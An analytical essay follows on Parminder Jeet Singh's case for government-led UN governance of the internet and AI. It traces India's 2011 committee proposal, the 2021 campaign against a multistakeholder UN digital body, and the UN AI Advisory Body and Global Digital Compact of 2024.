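# Parminder Jeet Singh's case for governing AI through the United Nations

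## Singh and the dispute over who should govern the internet

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher on digital society who argues that governments, meeting as equals at the United Nations, should write the world's rules for digital technology. For years he was executive director of IT for Change, a Bangalore NGO that works on digital technology and social change from the standpoint of developing countries. He advised the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, and sat on two UN working groups, one on improving the Forum and one on new arrangements for global internet policy. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Parminder Jeet Singh*, he also served on the Indian government's Committee of Experts on Data Governance Framework. The dispute over his position began with the internet. He later extended his argument to data and AI, and the same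 dispute resurfaced in a 2021 open letter against a proposed UN digital body.

Two ways of making decisions competed. In one, multilateral governance, governments make the rules, each accountable for its own country, usually through a treaty body or the UN. For example, in Dubai in December 2012, states were renegotiating a telecommunications treaty at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for the field, when Iran called for a vote on adding a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. Only governments voted, and the addition passed by 77 votes to 33, as Singh recounted in *A false consensus is broken*, a column for the newspaper The Hindu.

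In multistakeholder governance, companies, technical bodies and civil society take part alongside governments, in some versions as equals. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the American non-profit that manages the internet's names and addresses, works this way. Singh (2012) noted in *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control* that ICANN approved the .xxx domain although most governments objected. It could do so because governments only advise it.

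### What the 2005 summit left open

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, set the terms of the dispute. At the time, the US government alone supervised the internet's root, the master directory of names and numbers, and almost every other country objected. The summit did not settle the matter, but its closing text, the Tunis Agenda, set up the Internet Governance Forum, where participants hold discussions without making decisions. The agenda also promised "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments deal "on an equal footing" with international public policy on the internet while staying out of day-to-day technical work.

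Accounts of the Forum's creation differ in tone. Markus Kummer, writing in the LSE Media Policy Project's *Reflections on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* (2015), found it remarkable that heads of state gave up part of their decision-making power and invited others in as equals. Singh wrote in his 2014 article *Global Internet governance* that the United States and its allies resisted even the Forum, and that developing countries pushed it through, hoping it would produce recommendations.

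Enhanced cooperation made no progress. In *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from*, Singh (2012) accused rich governments, business and the technical community of first hoping everyone would forget the promise and then announcing that the Forum already fulfilled it. The wording favours him. The Tunis paragraph is about enabling governments to do their job, and a meeting where everyone takes part as an equal and nobody makes decisions is poorly suited to that. But the Agenda does not require a new institution. Another paragraph allows for a "suitable framework or mechanisms, where justified", which lets states argue that none is justified.

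The UN twice set up a working group on the promise of "enhanced cooperation". The first, created under a 2012 General Assembly resolution, had to recommend how to carry out the promise in full. It finished in May 2014 with no recommendations, and its chair blamed "the complexity and political sensitivity of the topic" in a report quoted by the Cyber Policy Portal. In December 2015, a ten-year review of WSIS renewed the Forum for another decade and called for a second group. A commentator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments* complained that nobody had worked out in ten years what the term meant, and predicted "another exercise in futility". The second group had 22 member states and 20 members from outside government, according to UNCTAD (2018), the UN trade and development body, and Singh took part for civil society. Gurumurthy and Chami, the leaders of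 IT for Change, recorded in *Global Digital Compact* (2023) that both groups disbanded without resolution.

### India's proposal of 2011

India had put forward a concrete plan before either group met. On 26 October 2011 Dushyant Singh, a member of parliament (not Parminder Jeet Singh), presented it to the General Assembly in *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)* (2011). The committee would have 50 member states, chosen for equitable geographical representation, and would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. Four advisory groups would meet back to back with it and make recommendations, one each for companies, for civil society, for engineers and academics, and for international bodies, including intergovernmental ones. The committee would also take the Forum's discussions as input. It would report directly to the General Assembly every year,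 and its research wing would get most of its money from domain name registration fees.

India listed seven tasks for the committee: to develop international internet policies, oversee the bodies that run the technical side of the internet, help states negotiate treaties, deal with development, promote human rights, arbitrate disputes and manage crises. The second task, which included oversight of "global standards setting", caused most of the controversy.

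By Singh's account, his NGO, IT for Change, asked for a similar body at a UN consultation in December 2010. It then brought a paper proposing a "UN Committee for Internet Related Policies" to a meeting of Indian, Brazilian and South African officials and activists in Rio de Janeiro in September 2011. There, officials from the three governments drafted a recommendation for a new UN body, and India went to the General Assembly about seven weeks later. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, relayed a newspaper report that the Indian government had consulted no other NGO on the Rio draft. Singh answered that other civil society groups were in the room at Rio, that the papers were public, and that seasoned diplomats do not let a small NGO hoodwink them. His answer seems fair but incomplete, since his own organisation had helped to design the committee he was defending in the press.

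In his main defence, the May 2012 column in The Hindu, Singh disputed two "misconceptions". One was that India wanted to take over the technical running of the internet. He replied that India was largely content with the existing system, objected only to American supervision of it, and wanted to move "exactly the same oversight, nothing more nothing less" to a body that represented all countries.

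India's text does not support this. The United States supervised ICANN through a contract, but the engineers who write internet standards organised themselves, and nobody had to adopt their standards. Oversight of standards would therefore have been a new power. The committee would also have had only 50 seats, so it would not have included all countries.

Singh has a stronger case against the other misconception, that the plan shut out everyone except governments. He pointed out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states, already made internet policy in much the same way, with governments deciding and stakeholder committees advising, and that the people attacking India's plan did not object to the OECD. In October 2012 he challenged critics to name any body making substantive global policy that gave outsiders a larger role,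 and complained that nobody did. The two structures are comparable, but this is weaker evidence that the critics were hypocrites, because one can accept a procedure among a few dozen states, most of them democracies, and still fear it in a body open to every kind of government.

Only states would have been members of the committee, and the other groups could only have advised it, so governments would have had the last word within the committee. India obscured this by assuring the General Assembly that it did not want governments "to have the last word". Singh openly takes the view that governments should have it.

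### Why governments should decide

He set out the reasoning most fully for the second working group, in Singh (2016), *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*. It starts by defining public policies as directions for action that legitimate political authorities lay down for a whole society, backed by state force if necessary. This definition covers tax, privacy, election manipulation, how platforms treat workers, and what companies may do with data that crosses borders. It does not cover the day-to-day assignment of domain names, although the Tunis Agenda also calls for public policy principles on managing the internet's critical resources.

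Next he argues that many of these questions are international. A digital company can easily move its legal seat, money, software and data between countries, while its regulators are national or even municipal. Few governments, especially in the South, feel they have much control.

Without a global public forum, Singh argued in 2016, others were making the rules for the internet. He pointed to the OECD, whose members had drawn up principles for internet policy that they wanted to apply worldwide. He also cited American law, which reaches other countries through American companies, and trade negotiations, in which the United States and the European Union were then arguing over whether data is a matter of commerce or of rights. AI was already among his concerns. With no public forum to take it up, he wrote, the world had to look to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had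 just founded to formulate best practice. In what is probably the strongest passage in the submission, he asked which global forum a developing country could turn to if it objected to how a foreign company handled its people's data, and he could find none.

The step from there to "governments must decide" is weaker than it looks. Singh's own text relies largely on defining governments as the agencies that make public policy, which does not explain why a company or an NGO should not share that authority. The Just Net Coalition, a civil society network he helped to organise, gave accountability as the reason in a paper he attached to his submission. The coalition argued that companies must serve their owners and shareholders, whereas a treaty binds a country only once its parliament has ratified it. Writing alone in 2014, Singh argued against multistakeholder governance, calling it "post-democratic"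 because it gives big business a formal political role that no electorate has conferred.

Companies and civil society keep a large but consultative role in this scheme. They bring evidence, argue in public and advise the governments that decide. Singh wrote that a global digital corporation "certainly cannot have an equal role in policy making", and he applies the same rule to NGOs, including his own.

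This is why the Forum could not stand in for enhanced cooperation. Singh accepts that everyone should be equal in a discussion, and says the Forum was built for that. But in the 2014 article he charged that a self-described "global Internet governance community", with backing from the United States and money from ICANN's domain fees, had largely captured the Forum and used it to block action on public policy. He gives no figures for the money, and the charge of capture is hard to check. His essay "A Fork in the Road to the Future of Global Internet Governance", in the following year's volume of the CyFy Journal, dealt with the NETmundial Initiative, a multistakeholder venture launched at the World Economic Forum's headquarters in Geneva. According to IT for Change's summary, *Future of Internet Governance*, he argues that the world must either improve its democratic institutions step by step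 or accept rule by elites who co-opt selected others. Gurumurthy and Chami later cited that essay, along with work of their own, when they wrote that the Forum had shrunk to a "talk shop" with a pro-corporate line.

By 2016, Singh no longer thought a committee was enough and called for a full UN agency for internet and digital issues, modelled on the World Health Organization. One of its early tasks would be to help negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves the details to later agreements. He doubted that the ITU could do the work because governments had organised it for technical questions. He also rejected leaving each issue to the UN body for its sector, because platforms, data and AI share features that a health or transport agency would miss.

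### The objection from authoritarian governments

In 2011, two days after India's statement, Sivasubramanian posted a message titled *India proposes Government controlled Internet* to an ICANN mailing list. Government control remained the critics' main objection. They argued that states that censor at home would hold seats, help write policy for everyone and supervise the bodies that keep the network running. *India's Move to Regulate Web Faces Opposition* (Prasad, 2012) reports that industry figures, parliamentarians and civil society representatives at a Delhi panel in September 2012 urged India to withdraw the plan.

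Singh thought the fear had some basis. In his November 2012 column, *Hyping one threat to hide another*, he wrote that states, including developed ones, were nervous about what the internet let their citizens do and were scrambling for some control over it. But he argued that very few had proposed more control over content at the ITU, that almost all developed countries and most developing ones did not support those proposals, and that the ITU decided by consensus. He thought the alarm served American companies, which stood to escape regulation altogether, including old public-interest duties such as carrying every rival's traffic without discrimination. In May, he had presented India's committee as a way for developing countries to avoid the "more authoritarian proposals" of China and Russia.

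Another Indian analyst, Pranesh Prakash, leaned towards something like the committee in *The web of our strife*, because he found the status quo unsatisfactory and the Russian and Chinese alternatives worrying. Carlton Samuels, replying to the November column on another ICANN list, was "not yet persuaded" (Samuels, 2012, in *a take on the ITU-ITR controversy*) that states are the best guardians of the global public interest.

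The Dubai conference opened days after that column, and on content it went much as Singh had predicted. By his account, states rejected or withdrew the drafts that would have tightened government control, and the final treaty excluded content from its scope. He had been too confident about procedure. Delegates had informally agreed to proceed by consensus, but they abandoned this when Iran asked for a vote. The text that passed was fairly harmless, and Singh considered it a basic principle that any telecommunications treaty should contain. But a majority had shown that it could outvote the objectors, and the United States and its allies refused to sign. India also held back, and Index on Censorship counted it among the few countries that sided with the US and the EU. Singh attributed India's hesitation to a lobbying campaign led by the Indian representative of an American telecoms company.

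By 2016 Singh had given some ground, saying that India's clause on overseeing the technical bodies should go because many people read it as breaking the Tunis rule against interfering in daily operations. He also had a new reply to the charge of "UN control". Nobody believes, he argued, that the UN has taken over national health or education policy just because it has agencies for both. Those agencies do research, build norms and help to draft treaties, which he said need the consensus of all members. The comparison is much stronger without the oversight clause, because the World Health Organization does not supervise hospitals. It still doesn't address what happens when authoritarian members help to write the norms. Singh's safeguard against that is consensus, but India's plan had not specified how its committee would make decisions.

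## The 2021 campaign against a UN digital body funded by companies

In 2018, the year the second working group on enhanced cooperation ended without agreement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In June 2019 the panel proposed three models for a new global system of digital cooperation. The most popular, "Internet Governance Forum Plus", would have built on the existing Forum. The plan that Singh and his allies fought in 2021 grew out of this model.

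Guterres took it up in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). His diagnosis was close to Singh's. He described existing arrangements as "highly complex and diffused" and wrote that, without a common entry point, developing countries in particular struggled to be heard. But he proposed a "strategic and empowered multi-stakeholder high-level body" attached to the Forum. This proposed body, which became known as the High-Level Multistakeholder Body, would "address urgent issues", coordinate follow-up to the Forum's discussions, and "relay proposed policy approaches and recommendations" to the institutions that set norms and make decisions. Guterres wrote that governments "remain at the centre" of digital cooperation, but his paragraph on the new body gave them no special place in it.

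Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which had run consultations for the UN, added details in a draft they circulated of *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020). The draft proposed a small leadership group that would include business leaders. It also listed, among the ideas with wide support, having the Forum propose "soft law" (norms without legal force) and raising more money from large companies that profit from the internet.

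In September 2020, a working group of the Forum's programme committee (officially the Multistakeholder Advisory Group) sketched three designs in *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020). One was a new body of about 25 ministers, chief executives and heads of organisations. Another put a leadership team of five or six inside the committee, and the third combined the committee and a high-level tier of about 20 in a single council. None would have let the new leaders make decisions for the Forum. The group could not agree which design to recommend.

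### The letter and Singh's part in it

On 5 March 2021 Singh posted an open letter to Guterres on the mailing list of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition and asked other groups to endorse it within two days. In the message, *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021), he wrote that 16 networks and organisations had initiated the letter. They included the Just Net Coalition, IT for Change, the Transnational Institute and Focus on the Global South. Another of the 16, the Latin American news agency ALAI, published the letter as *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* and counted more than 170 endorsing groups by 9 March.

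Singh campaigned for the letter and shared its main charge. In his message, he wrote that there were "strong hints" of a "pay to play" model and that Big Tech would obviously come to dominate the body. The message does not show that he drafted the letter, which carries no author's name, so its arguments belong to the signatories as a group.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories argued that the 2005 World Summit on the Information Society had kept the Internet Governance Forum's discussions separate from "enhanced cooperation", the process for governments to make policy. They said the proposed body would blur the two by seating ministers beside chief executives and passing policy recommendations upward, and they called it "'Enhanced Cooperation' in camouflage". The UN General Assembly had said that the two processes should stay distinct, and in December 2020 it had again noted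 the need for work on enhanced cooperation. The signatories also complained that an earlier UN working group on improving the Forum, on which Singh had sat, had considered and rejected many features of the plan.

The signatories had a point about procedure, since Guterres alone would decide whether to create the body and in what form. But the body would have conflicted with WSIS only if it made policy, and the letter's evidence that it would is poor. In an annex, the signatories quoted the 2019 panel on a plan to "incubate policies and norms", look for gaps in regulation and form groups to propose new rules. They presented this as the new body's job. Germany and the UAE attributed it to a different unit, the "policy incubator", and reported wide support for developing the Forum's existing groups instead of creating an incubator.

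Still, "empowered" is an odd word for a body that only passes on recommendations. A body that chooses which recommendations reach governments has some influence over policy, even if it writes none of it. The signatories feared that whatever this body relayed would be taken for global norms, because no other UN body made norms for the digital world. Their worry was reasonable if the Forum was going to start proposing soft law.

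The signatories also wrote that the Forum was "working well as a policy dialogue forum" and so needed no such body above it. In 2014, however, Singh had described the Forum as largely captured.

The campaigners were right that the planners wanted more money from companies. They complained that they could find no document on the fundraising strategy mentioned in the roadmap, but the final Options Paper had been public since September 2020. In *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020), the German Federal Foreign Office summarised the paper's funding proposal as contributions from "major digital enterprises as well as from states". The July draft had listed more UN funding only among the alternatives for further discussion. Germany and the UAE also saw a "risk of undue influence", so they wanted the Forum's secretariat to track donations openly.

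The "pay to play" charge is much weaker. According to the letter, the main proposal "suggests linking gaining a seat on it with providing funding support". The charge is based on one sentence in the working group's design for a 25-member body. The group wrote that some senior members would probably be more inclined to help pay for the Forum's secretariat, but added that nobody would be required to do so. The signatories printed that disclaimer in the letter's annex, and it contradicts the charge in the main text.

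The sentence is also hard to interpret as a company's bid for a seat. In a message to the working group, Walpen (2020), a Swiss official, said she had written an early draft of the paper with a colleague and the group's two co-chairs, one an Italian official and the other from a civil society network. The Options draft did include a "membership fee", but did not specify membership of what.

Singh's phrase "strong hints" was more cautious than the letter's main text, but it was still an exaggeration. Gurumurthy, speaking later for IT for Change, told the Forum without qualification that the roadmap's proposals offered "membership based on financial contributions". None of these papers made a seat on the body conditional on money.

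Finally, the signatories charged in their slogan that the UN was planning "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech". They argued that the largest companies would gain a global platform to resist regulation just as governments in the US and EU were moving to tighten it. The planned seats alone would not have put Big Tech in the lead. One member of the working group suggested 16 seats, four each for governments, companies, civil society and the technical community.

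The argument therefore depends on unequal resources. The working group expected members to rely on advisers from their own organisations, and Google can supply more of those than a small NGO can. This is a good reason to expect disproportionate influence, but it doesn't justify the word "led". The signatories also cited a World Economic Forum initiative that aimed to turn consultation with companies into shared decision-making, beginning with online issues. They noted that the two plans were similar but did not show that one had resulted from the other.

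### What they asked for instead

The letter ended with three requests: that Guterres shelve the body; that he limit "digital cooperation" to policy dialogue and helping UN agencies use technology in their programmes, "fully excluding any substantive policy roles"; and that he open a formal consultation on a democratic system of global digital governance, following the WSIS guidelines.

The second request explains why the signatories could accept company representatives as equals on the Forum's programme committee but reject them on the new body. The committee picks topics for a conference, and its decisions bind nobody. The signatories thought equal status for companies was harmless there but unacceptable wherever policy is made. Picking topics is clearly different from making policy, but the new body was mostly supposed to relay recommendations, which falls somewhere between the two.

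The third request was less concrete than earlier proposals. India had proposed a detailed plan for a committee in 2011, and Singh had proposed a full UN agency in 2016, but the signatories asked only for a process that might lead to a body of some kind. They called the lack of a governments-led body a "temporary vacuum", although it had already lasted more than 15 years.

### Whether companies should have a seat

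Civil society was divided. In the autumn of 2020, nine groups had written to Guterres to support the roadmap process, in a letter published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network. The signatories included Access Now, the Internet Society, the World Wide Web Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. They agreed that all stakeholders should take part, and their only complaint was that Guterres had consulted too little on choosing a technology envoy. Their letter did not mention the High-Level Multistakeholder Body, so it is evidence of support for the approach but not for that plan.

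Eight of the nine took a position on the body on 23 March 2021, two weeks after the campaign letter, in a statement with eight other groups that APC (2021) published. They wanted any new body to stay inside the Forum, keep within the Tunis Agenda and make no decisions for the Forum's community. They asked for a cost-benefit analysis before anyone created it, but did not ask the UN to drop it. They too named the growing power of large technology companies as a problem. Both camps wanted to keep the body out of decision-making, but they disagreed about whether a body with company members could be trusted to stay out of it, and about whether governments should make the decisions.

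One of the three general arguments for including companies is that they bring expertise. Guterres argued in the roadmap that the UN had to involve companies, engineers and civil society "from the beginning" to arrive at realistic policies. Global Partners Digital (2025), one of the groups behind both supportive letters, later argued similarly that policy made with non-state participants is better grounded in evidence and more feasible.

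Another is that private companies and volunteer engineers control much of what governments want to regulate. For example, Guterres noted that people had reported 70 million pieces of child sexual abuse material to an American clearing house in 2019, and he called on companies to scan for it more thoroughly. A government can order scanning, but the company has to build and operate it. Internet engineers wrote in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) that the internet's technical architecture had been developed and maintained through multistakeholder processes for decades.

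The third part is that companies may be more willing to follow norms they helped to write, especially when nobody can enforce them. Germany and the UAE hoped that policy recommendations would give governments and companies more reason to attend the Forum.

Companies' expertise and control are good reasons to consult them early and in detail, which Singh's scheme allows. But they do not entitle companies to share in the decision, just as a bank's knowledge of its own books does not entitle it to a vote on banking law. Compliance is a harder problem for Singh's side because a small country often cannot compel a foreign platform to do anything, as he stressed in 2016. Until a treaty exists, such a country may get more from a voluntary norm that the platform accepts, but a workable voluntary norm could also weaken the demand for a treaty.

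### The Leadership Panel

The UN went ahead with the high-level body under another name, calling for nominations to an "IGF Leadership Panel" by 29 November 2021. In the notice, which Media Rights Agenda relayed, the UN presented the Panel as a response to the roadmap's paragraph on the high-level body. UN News (2022) reported in August 2022 that Guterres had appointed the members. In the roadmap, the UN had also promised the technology envoy and an advisory body on AI that would include companies. Guterres announced the AI body in October 2023.

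The *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) includes the Panel's terms of reference. Ten members serve two-year terms: two each from governments, companies, the technical community and civil society, and two prominent individuals. Three representatives of the Forum's host countries sit ex officio, along with the programme committee's chair and the technology envoy. Companies therefore hold two of 15 places and governments up to five. The Panel advises on the Forum's strategy, promotes its results, passes them to other institutions and helps to raise money. It cannot make policy and is very different from the apex body that the signatories predicted.

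The Panel does take part in policy debates. It published a framework called "The Internet We Want" and argued for the Forum's role during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. In 2025 some of its members joined an informal sounding board for the 20-year review of WSIS, where enhanced cooperation was one of the topics. A panel with company members thus had a role, though only an advisory one, in the process that the signatories wanted governments to control.

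The result on funding is mixed. The terms prevent donors from buying a seat on the Panel by separating membership from donations to the Forum. But members are expected to seek donations. In 2025 the Forum's trust fund received over $500,000 from private sources, about a sixth of the $3 million a year that the Panel considers adequate for the secretariat. The Panel wants industry to give more, with the UN's regular budget as a complement.

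The Panel's chair was Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, whom a moderator at the IGF (2024) also introduced as a vice president of Google. The IGF's membership list includes his work on the protocols and his role in founding the Internet Society, but not Google. Counting only the two company seats therefore understates the industry's presence, though this does not prove that Google steered the Panel. Because the Panel meets under the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot learn who argued for what, and have little way to check how much the industry's presence matters.

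There is little evidence that the letter caused the narrower result. The limits on decision-making date from September 2020, six months before the campaign. *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-level Body* (2021) reports that participants at a UN consultation on 22 February 2021 had already objected to a separate or empowered body, mostly because it might overshadow the Forum. There is a stronger case that the letter prompted the rule separating seats from donations, which appears in the final terms but not in *Proposed Approach for the Multistakeholder High-level Body*, the UN's outline of the plan after the consultations. The terms give no reason for the rule, so this remains uncertain.

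## The UN's AI report and the Global Digital Compact of 2024

António Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, three years after he promised it in his roadmap. According to the body's press release (2024), its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google. Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members. All members served in a personal capacity.

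A body with technology executives in senior roles was now writing policy advice for governments, which is close to what the signatories of the 2021 open letter had feared. But the body only advised, and governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation, among themselves. This matches the rule Singh set out in 2016 that companies may advise as long as governments decide.

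### From norms to a light structure

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published two reports titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim version (2023) lists seven functions that an international system for AI should perform, but does not specify which institutions would perform them. It ranks the functions by "hardness", from scientific assessment as the softest to "compliance and accountability based on norms" as the hardest.

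The members did not call for a treaty in that seventh function. They wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also play an important role. Elsewhere in the interim report, they wrote more bluntly that self-regulation was not enough and that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed" to put public interests ahead of private ones. The two passages are compatible, because states can pass and enforce binding laws at home without a global treaty.

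They did say, though, that within two to three years an international process could assess whether AI needed treaties or other frameworks and negotiate them. Enforcement, verification and a shared emergency capacity, including "off-switches", would take longer. The members also wanted a "new organizational structure" with supervisory functions. Under their terms of reference, they could go further and make detailed recommendations for a new international agency, but they had to respect "industry prerogatives".

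The final version, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September 2024 with seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel of independent experts, to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year, for governments and other stakeholders
- a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems
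- a capacity development network, offering training, computing power and datasets
- a global fund for AI, to fill gaps in what poorer countries can do
- a global data framework, with common definitions and principles for looking after data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to coordinate the rest

None of these would make binding rules. The policy dialogue comes closest, but the members gave it four purposes: sharing good practice, building common understandings, letting states voluntarily report serious AI incidents, and discussing the scientific panel's findings. They did not include treaty negotiation, which had its own line in the interim timetable. The members themselves complained in the final report that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

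The report did not recommend an agency either. It said, under the heading "An international AI agency?", that states might need to consider one if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being, it wanted the small office to act as "glue". It proposed a place at the UN where governments could discuss AI, rather than one where they would write binding rules.

### What governments agreed to

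Member states adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. The final report had appeared three days earlier, too late to shape much of the text. The negotiators' fourth draft had already included a scientific panel.

In the Compact's section on AI, governments agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN. They also promised to help developing countries build AI capacity and to look for ways to pay for it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes the governance part as the "exploration of a UN role", which seems about right. The Compact is not legally binding and contains no requirements for AI developers.

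### Too much government, or too little

Many internet engineers thought governments had too much control over the drafting of the Compact. On 1 July 2024, 37 people, most of them veterans of the bodies that write internet and web standards, signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations*. They included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, who chaired the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel. The signatories warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", which they considered harmful to a network with no central control. They also objected that states were negotiating the text among themselves, leaving everyone else with "only weak ways to participate".

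The complaint about participation is hard to dispute. Gaballa wrote in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, for the Internet Society, that governments had finalised the text "with limited input from other stakeholders". The complaint about centralisation is weaker, because the signatories quoted no clause. Six weeks earlier, another technical community group, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, had welcomed a revised draft for proposing fewer duplicate forums and relying more on the WSIS arrangements (*Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting*, 2024).

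The engineers also did not mention AI. They based their case on the record of open standards bodies, but the leading AI models have no such history because companies build them in private. The letter is a good argument for keeping governments away from protocols, a position Singh had moved toward in 2016 when he gave up India's clause on overseeing the technical bodies. It has little bearing on who should make rules for AI companies.

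The Global Digital Justice Forum replied in August with *Why the people of the world need a Global Digital Compact* (2024). The forum is a coalition of development groups, trade unions and digital rights networks whose members include IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition. It called the fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist" and pointed out that, under the draft, governments were to work with companies, engineers and civil society "within their respective roles and responsibilities". That phrase would not have reassured every engineer, because it comes from WSIS, where states used it to keep public policy for themselves. The coalition also conceded that it "would have liked to see much deeper consultation".

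Other critics thought governments had conceded too much. A commentary on the fourth draft in Bot Populi (2024), a website on digital justice, criticised its "laissez-faire multistakeholderism". Under the draft, two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would settle the scientific panel's terms through negotiations between governments and consultations with others. The draft did not explain how the consultations would feed into the negotiations, or who counted as a legitimate stakeholder, so the commentators expected Big Tech to claim a place. They also objected to the draft's heavy reliance on private investment and philanthropy, and they read its plan for AI capacity as leaving developing countries to import foreign models and adapt them with local data. They wanted public funding instead, including a tax on digital companies and a research institution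 modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The engineers and the Bot Populi commentators could both be right, because governments controlled the drafting but left the companies' future role vague. Some civil society organisations were happier than either group. In ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a joint statement on the adoption, they welcomed the Compact's human rights framework and its provision for multistakeholder participation, but asked for more concrete commitments.

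Singh appears to have published nothing on the Advisory Body's reports or the Compact. IT for Change, which he no longer led, took part in the drafting consultations. In February 2024 Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of that organisation delivered a joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change (2024) to the diplomats steering the negotiations.

The coalition set out its fullest position in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*. It urged governments to "unequivocally reject the 'equal footing' multistakeholder model", which it blamed for entrenching corporate power, and to create a mechanism for enhanced cooperation separate from the Internet Governance Forum. Singh had argued for both in his own name by 2016. On AI, the coalition wanted binding common standards for design and use, compulsory human rights risk assessments before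 and after deployment, and a worldwide ban on letting machines control the launch of nuclear weapons. Singh's 2016 submission takes the same general direction but includes nothing as specific on AI.

The coalition and the Bot Populi commentators both differ from Singh over institutions. The coalition proposed to expand the ITU treaty that states had fought over in Dubai so that it would cover binding standards for data technologies, but Singh had doubted that the ITU was suited to such questions. The Bot Populi commentators endorsed the idea that no single mix of governments and stakeholders suits every digital issue, whereas he wanted one agency for all of them.

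### The argument over clubs

The Advisory Body's best-known finding is about who takes part in making AI rules. For the final report, its members examined seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declaration of the Bletchley summit on AI safety (2023)
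- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit that followed it (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022 to 2024)

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN report published in September 2024, examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

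The members also reported that just seven countries were party to everything in the sample. That number means little, because the sample includes a G7 statement and no country outside the G7 could have been party to it. The figure of 118 is more meaningful, but it leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and anything a country did only as a member of the African Union. So most countries were outside these groups, but they may still have had a say elsewhere. India belonged to one of the groups, the G20.

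Those who want AI rules made at the UN object first to this exclusion. Bremmer (2023), writing with other members of the Advisory Body, called the efforts of the G7, the European Union and the United States encouraging but noted that none was universal. Two people involved in the Advisory Body made the same point in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a July 2026 op-ed carried by the National University of Singapore. They wrote that at the UN "every country has a seat at the table", including those that will use AI without building it. They also wrote that AI companies "should be heard" but should not set the terms, which is close to Singh's rule.

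Their other objection is that clubs let the AI companies' home states write rules that everyone else ends up using. Singh made this complaint about the OECD's internet principles in 2016. The interim report contains a small example, since the Advisory Body took its definition of AI from the OECD. An admirer of the OECD could cite the same definition to show that a small group had produced something the whole UN found useful.

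Clubs of countries such as the G7 certainly move faster than the UN. The G7 opened its Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023 and had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by the end of October. The UN took three years just to convene its Advisory Body, and Guterres announced the appointment of the Compact's scientific panel only in February 2026, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*.

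Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the G7's Hiroshima code, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a session at a February 2026 summit. That is more than the Compact had obtained from any company, but the code is voluntary, and a company can report on its practices without changing them. The G7 can also lose interest in AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance*, found the subject mostly absent when G7 leaders met in Canada in June 2025.

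Governments with similar laws and courts may also be able to agree on more. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, produced a binding framework convention on AI in 2024, the same year the UN's full membership settled for a voluntary text. Singh had recommended a binding treaty of this kind for the UN in 2016. The Council's treaty counts against the view that only a universal body can turn principles into law.

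How much exclusion matters depends on the rule. A safety requirement for the largest models could work with only a few states on board, provided the developers are based in them. The G7 would not be enough even for that, because it leaves out China, which has its own AI industry and rules for AI services. But a rule on what foreign companies may do with a country's data may most affect the government of one of the 118 excluded countries.

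Few people now argue for governing AI only through clubs such as the OECD and the G7. The Advisory Body wanted its scientific panel to work with the OECD, whose working party on AI had commented on the interim report at the UN's request (OECD, 2024). In *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), the European Council on Foreign Relations urged the G7 to coordinate with the UN because overlapping forums risked shutting many countries out. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, wrote in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the series of high-level AI events had contributed to a system that marginalised the priorities of many developing countries. It made an exception for the summit India hosted in 2026, the first in the series held in the global South.

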